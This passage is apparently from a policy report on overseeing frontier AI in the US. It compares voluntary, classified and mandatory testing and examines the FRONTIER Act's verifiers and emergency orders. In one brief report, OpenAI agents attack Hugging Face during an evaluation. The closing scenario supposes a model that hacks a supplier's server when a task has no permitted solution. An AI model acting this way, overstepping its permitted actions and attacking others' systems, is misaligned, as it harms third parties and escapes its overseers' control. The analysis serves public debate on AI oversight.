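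The money would address the centre's most obvious weaknesses, such as its reliance on benchmarks. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to fund the centre each year. The legal basis would also give the centre only limited protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, so a director with awkward findings would still depend on a politician. A fixed term and a duty to publish would do more for the centre's independence than legal recognition alone.

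The draft would also have had the centre certify private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would have checked large developers every six months, and the audit requirements would have expired after three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Most of the opposition was to a different part of the draft, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology industry groups among the supporters. It lists consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among those who criticised the limits on states.

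### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists published a plan on 9 October that would keep the classified process but add an outside check. The Pentagon would appoint third-party assessors from among the federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run bodies that work for the government under long-term contracts. The plan names units of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way.

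These centres have secure buildings and experience of cyber work, and their contracts restrict outside income, so they have no stake in a developer's success. According to the plan, another layer of assessment would take time and money, but this is manageable because the staff and facilities already exist. Time may be the harder constraint, since the government has each model for at most 30 days.

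A more serious objection is that the assessors may not be independent of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already has contracts with them. An assessor that repeatedly told the NSA it had misjudged a model would be criticising part of its main customer. The arrangement would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a misconfigured tool, more reliably than politically awkward ones. Outsiders would still see little of the results.

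The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. Early access could give a bank or a security company an advantage over its rivals. Public criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, though they would not make the tests more accurate.

An earlier paper from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, proposes a new research centre of this kind for Commerce. The new centre could recruit from the same pool as industry, and it would work on measuring AI models in general as well as on their security risks. This would help the Commerce centre hire but would not oblige any developer to hand over a model.

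### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. The bill does not mention the Commerce centre. It would give the main supervisory role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.

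The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would place the heaviest duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess its safety plans, monitoring and handling of risks, including risks from models the developer uses only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months.

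The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers better terms than most evaluators get now. Developers would have to give them timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain the redactions, which the government could review if officials thought they went too far. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, which would allow the kind of spot check discussed in the previous section.

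Developers would still choose their verifiers and presumably pay them. To counter the resulting temptation to be lenient, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would rarely have to pay damages.

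Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is how the bill defines acceptable protection. No test measures this, and two competent verifiers with the same test results could disagree because they might differ about how many people would attempt an attack or how much a medical discovery is worth.

The limit of 10^26 operations may become too high over time, because better methods allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing, and the under secretary could raise the limit but not lower it. The law could therefore fail to cover a dangerous model because its developer had trained it efficiently. On the other hand, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues in a statement that rules tied to size and spending spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

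#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it does not require a government test before release. A provisional order normally lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

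The Secretary would need evidence quickly, and the bill does not say which office would produce it. If Commerce had already published relevant test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making the finding for a final order, but not for a provisional one. The Commerce centre is the obvious body to do this work, so the bill could make the centre more important without naming it.

The bill would also limit the government by making its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend a model by other means. Under the bill, a developer could challenge such an order in court if officials had relied on that kind of risk to justify it without following the procedure.

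#### After the November elections

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The outlook changed when Democrats won election majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

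The July version would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, and it has no expiry date. Trahan's version would reportedly override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would require more incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors.

Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Trahan will need to reintroduce hers in January unless both chambers pass it within weeks. Democrats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Even if the bill passed quickly, it could take two years to produce evidence, plus the time needed to issue the first licence. The July version allows 180 days for writing the rules, a year after the first licence for the largest developers to hire a verifier, and six more months for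 the first report.

### Mandatory testing before release

Some proposals go further. H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

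The best argument for compulsory testing is that it treats competitors alike. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that gives testers six weeks may lose customers to a rival that gives them none. Compulsory testing removes that disadvantage and also covers developers that would otherwise refuse.

One objection to compulsory testing before release is that a queue for government tests could delay useful products, especially if the testing body had a budget of only $10 million. Another is that the tests may come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any customer was involved. Compulsory tests would also do little about weights that foreign developers publish abroad, since Americans could still download them.

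The lack of an agreed pass mark is a much bigger problem for compulsory licensing than for compulsory access. A licensing body has to decide which models are too dangerous to sell, and evaluators cannot yet judge that with much confidence. Compulsory access, under which developers must hand over the final version of a model with enough time to test it, only requires the tests to be informative, and many are. The case for it is therefore considerably stronger than the case for a compulsory licence. The government could keep a power to stop a release in an emergency, when it has more evidence than a single score.

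### One model under three schemes

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and plans to release it to selected partners on 1 April and to the public on 1 May. With its safeguards off, the model can take over a well-protected simulated network. It also has a rare fault that sometimes makes it attack other people's computers when a task has no permitted solution.

Under a voluntary scheme, the developer offers a near-final version to a government institute in mid-March. The testers discover the hacking ability and tell the developer, which alone can postpone the release. The developer strengthens a filter and keeps its release date. The public learns the result if the institute publishes it, which UK AISI probably would and the Commerce centre, at present, probably would not. If the developer had offered nothing, the institute could not have started testing until 1 May, with the same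 access as any customer.

Under the classified scheme, the developer asks in February whether its model is covered. Officials run secret benchmarks and answer that it is, perhaps without revealing the threshold. The government gets access on 2 March, 30 days before the partners do. NSA specialists learn which kinds of real software the model can break into, and other agencies can start to strengthen federal networks. From April, partners such as banks and utilities can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Officials cannot use the order to stop the release, and the public may never hear of the review. The review does not detect the rare fault, because the benchmarks measure hacking ability.

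A mandatory scheme could combine the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act with a law that requires developers to submit the final version of a model 60 days before anyone outside receives it. The testers would get the model at the end of January and would also have time to attack its safeguards and study its conduct. They would report to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a provisional order even if the developer objected, and would have to send it to committees of Congress within three days. The developer could ask for a hearing, see the information behind the order and argue that a test on a simulated network without defenders does not show an imminent catastrophe, and it may well win. If it improved its safeguards instead, the Secretary might lift the order. The bill requires publication of final orders but not of provisional ones, so the public might have to rely on the report that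 the developer must publish at release.

No one tested the model on a task with no permitted solution in any of the three cases. In August, a customer's agent gets such a task and breaks into a supplier's server. Under the voluntary and classified schemes, the developer has no duty to tell the evaluators. Under the mandatory scheme, it must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Whether breaking into a single server counts would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.
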